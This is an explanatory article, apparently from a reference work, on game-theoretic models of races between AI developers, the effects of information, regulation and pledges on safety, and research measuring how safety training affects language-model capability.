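With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. They could reach this point gradually. If both start at complete safety, a team that makes a small cut gains ε and loses only ε/2, so both make cuts. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning is worth less when disaster is likely. At 0.5 the gain no longer exceeds the loss, so the cuts stop.

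With five teams, the same formula gives *s* = 0.2 and a risk of 80 per cent. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before from a small cut in safety.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its safety accordingly. Suppose there are two teams and each sets its safety in proportion to its capability, so that *s* = *kx*. The more capable team still has the higher score, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ, the probability that its rival is less capable.

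An extra unit of capability adds only 1 − *k* to a team's score, because the team spends the rest on safety. Cutting safety by ε therefore improves a team's position as much as ε/(1 − *k*) of extra capability would, and its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. As before, winning instead of losing is worth *se*, which is now *kxe*. So

- the gain from the cut is ε*kxe*/(μ(1 − *k*));
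- the cost is ε*x*/μ, since the team bears the extra risk only if it would have won anyway.

Setting these equal gives *ke* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, the gain is *n* − 1 times as large relative to the loss, so the general rule is *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team's safety is half its capability (*s* = *x*/2). The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

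### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level, above which the second team would gain by overtaking.

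A leader with a margin of 0.1 over a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) can choose a safety level of only 0.1, while one with a margin of 1 or more can be completely safe. When two teams draw capabilities between 0 and 1, the average margin is 1/3, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
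|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

As expected, risk falls when capability matters more or enmity is lower. More surprisingly, risk is lowest under ignorance in every row.

In the second row, two teams that don't know their own capabilities are both completely safe. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose from an unsafe AI. If each team learns its own capability, a team with 0.2 out of a possible 2 knows that it will probably lose. Its precautions will matter only in the one race in ten that it wins, so it cuts its safety to 0.1. Usually a stronger rival wins and the cut does no harm, but sometimes both teams are weak and the winner has taken few precautions.

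Strong teams do not make up for this by being more careful than before. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of at most μ/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is never more than the μ/(*en*) it would have chosen without knowing its capability. This is because capable teams give up part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. A small cut in safety then lets a team overtake more rivals than it would if everyone were equally careful, so strong teams are under pressure too.

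Public information has a different effect because teams can see the gap between them. A team that is far ahead knows it has room to be careful, while two nearly level teams know that any precaution may lose them the race. Narrow margins are more common than wide ones. With two teams and μ = 1, half of all races have a margin below about 0.3. Once the margin is wide enough for the leader to be completely safe, widening it further adds no safety, so wide margins do not compensate for narrow ones.

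The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* summarises these results by saying that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The third row of the table is an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper. Risk there falls from 56 to 42 per cent when private information becomes public. With *e* = 0.5, the second team minds losing less, so a leader needs a margin of only 0.5 to be completely safe, which it has in a quarter of races. With private information, a team cannot see its margin, and even the strongest possible team would choose a safety of only 2/3.

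When capability matters a great deal, private information is much safer than public information. For two bitter rivals with μ = 10, the formulas give a risk of about 1 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public information. This is because the winner takes risks under private information only if both teams are weak, while under public information even two very strong teams take risks if they are close in capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later found that adding luck to the race can make public information safer.

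"Information" here means only knowledge of capability. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably beneficial, but that publishing source code and scientific results, and possibly revealing capabilities, could make the race closer. In the extreme, a developer might be unable to win while using any safety method that caused delay or limited performance. At the time, researchers at leading companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, already presented their latest work regularly at conferences.

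Publishing source code not only informs rivals but also helps them catch up. Under the public-information formula, if two bitter rivals have μ = 2 and sharing halves every gap between them, their race becomes the one with μ = 1, and the risk rises from 42 to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues, however, recommended sharing technology and discoveries to build trust, and warned that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach. Sharing may reduce enmity while also removing the lead that would have let one team be careful, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

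### When extra teams help

Adding teams usually raises the risk. It never lowers the risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or when they know everybody's. It sometimes does when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at μ = 1 but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent at μ = 5.

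A team with private information takes risks only if its capability is below *en* − *e* + 1. At *e* = 0.5 this threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so extra rivals lead more teams to take risks. But the most capable team wins, so the winner has taken risks only if every team is below the threshold. With μ = 5, this happens in 9 per cent of races between two teams and about 8 per cent of races between five. The best of five weak teams also tends to be nearer the threshold than the better of two, and so takes less risk. In races where every team is below the threshold, the average risk is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

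This is a weak argument for having more competitors. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, and at that point the risk with two teams has already fallen to about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting up teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

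They recommended encouraging teams to merge instead. With μ = 1 and no information, merging five bitter rivals into two would reduce the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. Joint projects and common aims could also reduce the risk by lowering enmity. Technology largely determines how much capability matters, but funders could favour lines of research in which skimping on safety gains little.

Bostrom's book lists further benefits of collaboration, including slower progress, less damage from conflict and a fairer division of the gains. He also suggests that rivals should start collaborating early, while nobody knows who would gain most from an agreement. This resembles the result about ignorance, since a team that does not know it is ahead has less reason to hold out for better terms.

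### Testing the assumptions

The abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), ends with a new sentence saying that if the results persist in more realistic models, they point to ways of making AI development safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought Bostrom's version of the model was too simple to fit reality well and was valuable mainly for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

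The model leaves out the danger that Shulman had started with, that one team might be more cavalier than the rest, because it assumes that all teams have the same enmity and know exactly how dangerous a given level of safety is. If one of two teams wrongly believes there is no danger, then with μ = 1, *e* = 1 and no information, that team chooses a safety of 0 and its rival chooses 0.5. The mistaken team wins seven races in eight, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Differences in attitude could therefore matter as much as the competitive pressure that the model describes.

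Another assumption is that there is one winner and that coming second is worth no more than coming last. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in the model can be high either because the rivals are hostile or because the technology may give its owner a very large advantage. Two hostile states developing a new fighter jet would probably not take great risks, since neither would lose much by coming second. The same may hold for AI if progress is gradual and laggards can catch up. For two teams with μ = 1 and no information, reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero, so the risk depends heavily on how much of the benefit goes to the winner alone. Katja Grace (2023) also objects to the comparison with an arms race because the eventual winner may be the AI itself. The model already allows for this, because a team that wins with an unsafe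 AI gets nothing if disaster follows, but teams will behave as the model predicts only if they believe this.

The teams also choose their level of safety only once, while real developers make many decisions over several years. Developers may become more careful as they see signs of danger, or hold back as long as a rival does the same. They may also keep responding to each other's safety cuts with their own. Armstrong and colleagues mention a step-by-step process as a possible refinement, and later researchers built repeated and dynamic models, in some of which rivals can also jointly cause the disaster.

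Perhaps the model's most important assumption for AI is that each unit of safety reduces performance by a full unit. Brundage doubted that safety and capability were so independent in practice, and suggested that they might support each other in systems that work closely with people. With a lower alignment tax, where each unit of safety reduces performance by only half a unit, a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. Capability then counts for twice as much relative to safety, which is equivalent to doubling μ. For two bitter rivals who start at μ = 1, the risk falls from 50 to 0 per cent with no information, from 67 to 33 with private information, and from 67 to 42 with public information. Safety methods that reduce performance less therefore lower the risk even if the teams remain as hostile as before. If safety improved performance, the race would push teams towards it.

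The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, though Brundage thought that customters might reward safety. Buyers could, for example, pay every team, win or lose, a premium that rises with its safety and reaches a quarter of the prize's value at complete safety. For two bitter rivals with μ = 1 and no information, this would raise equilibrium safety from 0.5 to 0.75 and cut the risk from 50 to 25 per cent. A regulator who enforced a minimum safety of 0.8 would cut the risk to 20 per cent. Both measures can work without trust between the teams, but they require someone outside the race who can judge how safe a system is.

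One reader of the notes was not persuaded by Brundage's points, arguing that cases where customers or the technology itself already encourage safety need no attention, and that people should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage it. That is reasonable advice about where to direct effort, but it does not help estimate how likely developers are to neglect safety, because the favourable cases matter as much to that estimate as the others.

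Finally, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model. A losing team's carelessness therefore does no harm, which may make the race look safer than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the overall level of safety depend on both rivals, as it might if each ran dangerous tests during the race. Each team then benefits less from its own precautions, and some of that benefit goes to its rival, so it takes fewer of them. If two bitter rivals with μ = 1 and no information contribute equally to overall safety, and luck plays no part, their formula implies that each team's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

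## Repeated races, regulation and cooperation, 2018 to 2024

In the 2013 race model, each team makes a single decision about safety. In practice, developers make many such decisions, sell products along the way and copy successful rivals. The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues built a race model with these features to find out when regulation would help, and researchers tested it in the laboratory in 2026. In *To regulate or not* (2019, journal version 2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues concluded that regulation helps only in some races and does harm in others.

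### A race in many steps

Two teams race to complete *W* steps of development. In each round a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Safe play costs *c* per round and takes the team forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and takes the team forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 1.5, a team that always plays safe finishes a 90-step race in 90 rounds, and one that never does finishes in 60.

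In each round the teams also share a benefit *b* from selling what they have built so far, divided in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains, and one that ignores them half the time has half that probability. An unsafe team may also be caught in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round.

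Han and colleagues compared three strategies: always playing safe, never playing safe, and playing safe in the first round, then copying the rival's previous move in each later round.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate successful behaviour rather than work out their best choice, as the teams in the 2013 model do. Their population usually has 100 players, who race in pairs and compare results. The better another player is doing by comparison, the more likely a player is to copy its strategy. Occasionally, a player tries a different strategy at random.

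Between the safe and unsafe strategies, the one that spreads is the one more likely to take over when a single player adopts it and everyone else plays the other. In a large population, this is the strategy with the higher total when its payoffs against a safe opponent and an unsafe one are added together. The same sum identifies the less risky choice in the stag hunt.

### The two thresholds

Suppose the prize is so large and so close that sales and safety costs along the way hardly matter. Han and colleagues average each team's payoff over the rounds it plays, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more per round. Two safe teams each get half the prize over *W* rounds. If that counts as 1, then

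- a safe team gets 0 against an unsafe one, which finishes first;
- an unsafe team gets 2*s*(1 − *p*) against a safe one, since it wins the whole prize, *s* times as fast, unless disaster strikes;
- two unsafe teams get *s*(1 − *p*) each.

Both teams are better off playing safe if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Safe play spreads if 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). When unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the thresholds for *p* are 33 and 78 per cent.

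| Disaster probability *p* | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Better for both teams | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safe | Safe |

According to Han and colleagues, a regulator needs to enforce safety only when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, because only then do teams drift into behaviour that leaves them worse off. Above that range, the danger is enough to deter them. Below it, enforcing safety lowers welfare in the model. At a risk of 20 per cent, for example, it would reduce each team's payoff from 1.2 to 1.

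In the middle zone, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 per cent, so the teams need a penalty or a reward. Above 67 per cent, they form a stag hunt, so good evidence about the rival's conduct might be enough.

### How far to trust the lower threshold

The claim that regulation can do harm depends on the model's definition of welfare. If a team could win the prize only once and did not care when, two unsafe teams would get 1 − *p* each instead of *s*(1 − *p*). Any risk would make safety better for both, but safe play would spread only if the risk were above 67 per cent, however fast unsafe teams were. The argument for tolerating risk therefore assumes that speed is valuable in itself, perhaps because a team that finishes early can start on something else. That assumption is reasonable for a series of ordinary products, but not if a disaster would prevent any further races.

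Welfare in the model also means the teams' own average payoff, so it leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a disaster in an unsafe race also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33 to about 3 per cent. Han and colleagues studied disasters that also hit the other team, but neither threshold changed, because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has already lost the prize.

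More competitors make the conflict worse. With *N* teams, safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five teams with *s* = 1.5, this threshold is 94 per cent, while the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe teams.

The chance of exposure affects neither threshold, because an exposed team loses only its sales. Even losing them for many later rounds does not change the result, since the prize is worth so much more. A penalty matters only if it affects the prize. With a disaster risk of 60 per cent, safe play would spread if a regulator could take the prize away from about 45 per cent of unsafe teams.

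Copying the rival's last move doesn't protect a careful team either, because by the time the team responds, it is a round behind and the rival finishes first. Askell and colleagues had expected repetition to make cooperation easier, since a team that cheats early can expect retaliation later. But a short race for a huge prize ends before retaliation can hurt the team that cheated.

When the prize is a long way off, income along the way matters more, and Han and colleagues found that teams could be too careful. In their example, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, so two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − *p*) each. If nobody exposes unsafe conduct, unsafe play is better for both teams up to a risk of 50 per cent, but teams that copy their rivals begin to displace unsafe ones at 25 per cent. This result depends on the payoff table, which gives a copying team no risk of disaster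 even after it has switched to unsafe play. If copying teams bore the same risk as their rivals, they would start to spread only at 50 per cent, and the excess caution in this example would disappear.

### Networks and pledges

In the original model, every player is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about 1,000 players on networks. Little changed on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours. On networks with a few very well-connected players and many poorly connected ones, unsafe play became rarer under nearly all conditions, which reduced the need for regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggested that regulators could steer a whole population by concentrating on a small, influential minority. However, frontier AI development looks more like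 the original model than a large network, because it involves a handful of developers who all compete with one another.

A regulator who wants to act only in the middle zone has to know *p* and *s*, which are hard to measure before a technology is widely used. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this problem. Before a race, each team may pledge to play safe, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. If a team breaks its pledge, either its rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also loses some of its own speed. A team that openly refuses to pledge faces no punishment.

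In the simulations, teams that openly refused to pledge came to dominate when the risk was low, and teams that pledged and punished cheats came to dominate when it was intermediate. Refusing is the worse choice at intermediate risks because pledging teams play unsafe against anyone who has not pledged. At a risk of 60 per cent, two teams that keep their pledges get 1 each, while a refuser gets only 0.6. When Han and colleagues removed the pledges and let players punish all unsafe conduct severely at little loss to themselves, safe play also spread where the risk was low, which counts as over-regulation in the model.

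The scheme depends on effective punishment. In the most favourable simulations, a cheat's speed fell from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team, and the punisher lost only 0.3. When punishers lost as much speed as the cheats they punished, some cheats survived. The model also assumes that a team can tell when its rival has broken a pledge. It still leaves out outsiders, so the scheme would let two willing teams take a risk that was low for them but serious for others.

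### Why AI may lack the usual safeguards

Companies in many industries gain by reaching the market early and still sell products that are acceptably safe. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked in a 2019 paper why drug companies, for instance, do not race to the bottom. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers had made carelessness expensive enough to raise the "bottom" to an acceptable level, so that companies compete above it.

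They gave several reasons why this might not yet work for AI. Customers can't inspect a complex model any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure might be irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident, because even experts struggle to predict how a neural network will fail.

Much of the harm also falls on people who are not customers. A court may buy a program that predicts reoffending, but defendants suffer if it is biased. Some harms, such as declining trust in online information, are so diffuse that nobody could hold a single company responsible for them. Askell and colleagues used Microsoft's request for regulation of facial recognition to show how a company might prefer safeguards but find that they cost more than they return.

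Regulators need detailed technical knowledge and may move too slowly. Companies can also relocate, so countries may relax their rules to compete for them. Sudden progress would weaken all these safeguards at once. A company whose system for cyberattack and defence was ten years ahead of everyone else's could profit from it without pleasing any customers, and a lawsuit afterwards might come too late.

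Even a company that was sure to be first would therefore invest in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators rewarded it. Rivals reduce that investment further by making speed more valuable. At worst, the winner ends up with a system so risky that it was barely worth building. In this account, unlike in the 2013 model, a company may neglect safety even without rivals, and competing companies may neglect it very little if the rewards for safety are strong or being first brings little advantage.

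### When cooperation holds

Askell and colleagues wanted companies to keep competing, and an agreement on safety could still let them compete on research and products. An agreement to end a price war would be bad for the public, because price wars benefit customers even though they hurt the companies. A race to the bottom on safety hurts both companies and customers.

They identified five things that make such cooperation more likely. In the example of the two labs, whose payoffs were originally 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperation becomes easier if

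- each lab is more confident that the other will be careful;
- mutual care is worth more than 3;
- being careful alone is worth more than 1;
- being hasty alone is worth less than 4;
- mutual haste is worth less than 2.

With the original payoffs, trusting a rival more makes no difference by itself, but it can matter once the payoffs change. If the payoff for mutual haste fell to 0 and the others stayed the same, a lab would be careful against a hasty rival but hasty against a careful one. More trust in its rival would then give the lab more reason to rush. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

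Customers can raise the payoff for care by paying extra for safety, while courts and regulators can lower the payoff for haste by imposing damages and fines. Companies can also act on their own. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals and risks, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

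Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation needs outside support. The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties. Two industries are a small sample, but the difference fits the simulations of pledges, in which cheats survived when punishment was weak.

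### How much luck there is in a race

The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues made winning partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and over 99 per cent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

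Competition does little harm when luck mostly decides the winner, because a state that skips precautions gains hardly any advantage. As *m* approaches zero, states choose complete safety. The risk generally rises as leads become more decisive, so the 2013 model is close to the worst case in this respect.

Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. Under public information, the danger comes from states that know they are almost level, and they quickly become more careful when a small cut in safety no longer settles the race. Under private information, it comes largely from weak states that know they are weak, and their behaviour changes much more slowly. States that do not know even their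 own capability are still at least as safe as those that know only their own, a result from 2013 that holds at every level of luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible. American spending soared, and work became secret and hurried. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased the urgency anyway.

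They concluded from the model that a state which wrongly believes a breakthrough is certain and close will take risks that gain it little, so unfounded excitement about a technology can be dangerous. In the model, states can also differ in how much they mind a disaster. A cautious state chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against another cautious one, so the reckless state makes both more dangerous.

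### The danger of a rival that is behind

In the 2013 model with public information, a wider lead never makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a lead can still make a race more dangerous, because the state that is behind may gamble.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, unless its rival ends the race first. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −*e*, but a disaster gives both states −1, where *e* is less than 1.

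A simplified calculation shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits. Let *r* be the probability that deploying now settles the race, by victory or disaster, and *d* the probability of disaster. Let *e* be the harm of losing to the rival, on a scale where winning is 0 and disaster is 1. Deploying reduces the expected harm from losing by *re* but adds an expected harm of *d* from disaster, so the state gambles if *re* is greater than *d*. With *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.11, a bitter enemy (*e* = 0.9) gambles because *re* is 0.27, while a milder rival (*e* = 0.3) waits because *re* is only 0.09.

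If the bitter enemy catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version of the technology that it understands better, so the race may become safer. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, that state holds back while it is behind and takes risks only once it has caught up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. Lower enmity never increases the risk in either model.

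Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both hold back until they know more. An improvement that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore end their restraint. Once states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, further improvements reduce the danger. These calculations assume that states coordinate on the safest available equilibrium, and the risks could be higher if they don't.

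The model describes states that compete for military or political advantage, but Stafford and colleagues note that similar dynamics occur between technology companies. For rival states, they suggest that outsiders could help the weaker side catch up or help the leader pull further ahead, but they think reducing enmity may be a better first choice. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the trailing state leaves the race and the leader shares other technical knowledge with it. Both sides can have reason to keep such a bargain without outside enforcement, unless they are too close in capability.

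### The price of computing power

Teams in the models above start with a given capability or acquire it by chance. Real developers buy much of their capability, especially as computing power (compute). Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* whether a government or cloud provider could make a race safer by changing the price of compute.

Each developer in the model divides its compute between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with safety compute raised to the power α, but shrink with performance raised to the power θ. A high θ means more powerful systems are much harder to make safe, while a negative θ means better performance makes safety easier. Better performance also improves a developer's chance of winning. In the main version of the model, any developer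 can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses.

If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by about 29 per cent when θ = 2, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety lowers it. When θ = 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes a race between identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is lower, cheaper compute is safer, because developers can afford more of both and the added safety outweighs the added risk.

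In the 2013 model, a unit of safety always reduces performance by the same amount. Here the effect of safety on performance depends on the technology, and rivalry does much less damage if safer systems also perform better. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example, because people are unlikely to buy one that isn't both capable and safe.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend its cheap compute on safety. This works only if the reward for winning is fixed, since a developer that also valued greater performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because it may speed up the race while the other developers can still compete.

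Whether it is safer to subsidise the more careful developer depends on why that developer is more careful. If one developer believes safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried one is safer. But if they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one. Helping the more worried developer pushes its rival to cut corners to keep up. Helping the less worried one relieves that pressure, and the more worried one gives up less safety in response than its rival would. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computer across many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them mathematically, so there may be exceptions.

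## Whether making models safe costs capability, 2021 to 2026

In the 2013 race model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's performance by one unit, and the danger falls sharply if safety lowers performance by less. Since about 2021, researchers have been able to measure how safety affects the performance of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their results range from a large loss to a clear gain, partly because they measured different kinds of safety and compared the safer model with different alternatives.

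### How preference training works

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but doesn't reliably do what people ask. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, for a story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more story requests instead of a story.

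In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three steps to produce InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions better.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
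3. The first model answered requests from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model's parameters to raise its scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model to give answers that human raters like, so it makes the model safe only if the raters can recognise safe answers and prefer them. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

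### Early results

According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" was first recorded in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic measured this tax, or loss of capability, for a method that needs no training. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two code-writing tests, the samples made small models worse but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse. The researchers warned that more intensive methods might reduce capability more.

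Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time when the two models were the same size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT added made-up information in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent.

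The training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the third step, though the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models using separate human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models lost a lot of ability after this training, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when given no worked examples and about the same when given some. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

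That conclusion holds if the alternative is a raw pretrained model, which is hard to use. But a careless competitor would train its model to be helpful and leave out the harmlessness training, which would make it much like InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had not trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests, and when they told it to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, though training on both worked, especially in larger models. The early results therefore show that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but they are weaker evidence of what a developer gives up by adding harmlessness.

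### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, allowed a sharper test. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 in January 2025. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model safety training with one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions. In one set, each answer was a refusal after a brief, fixed line of thought. In the other, a longer chain of reasoning preceded each answer. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

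| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long-reasoning safety training | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With brief-refusal safety training | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on brief refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Accuracy may have fallen because the examples taught the model to stop thinking early. Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable for developers who train reasoning before safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) went further and included inevitable loss in its definition of the safety tax.

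The loss in capability depends heavily on the model and the method. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening one model's alignment lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82 to 66 per cent, while the same treatment lowered a second model's score only from 57 to 55 per cent.

Training fewer parameters also helps preserve capability. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full training adjusts 16.8 million parameters, while the smallest version of LoRA trains 8,192. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability.

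In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, attacked the conflict directly. At each training step, their method works out one adjustment to the parameters that would improve safety, *a*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that *a*·*r* is negative, it replaces *a* with

*a* − (*a*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*,

which removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. For example, if *r* is (0, 1) and *a* is (3, −1), the corrected adjustment is (3, 0). The correction is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up.

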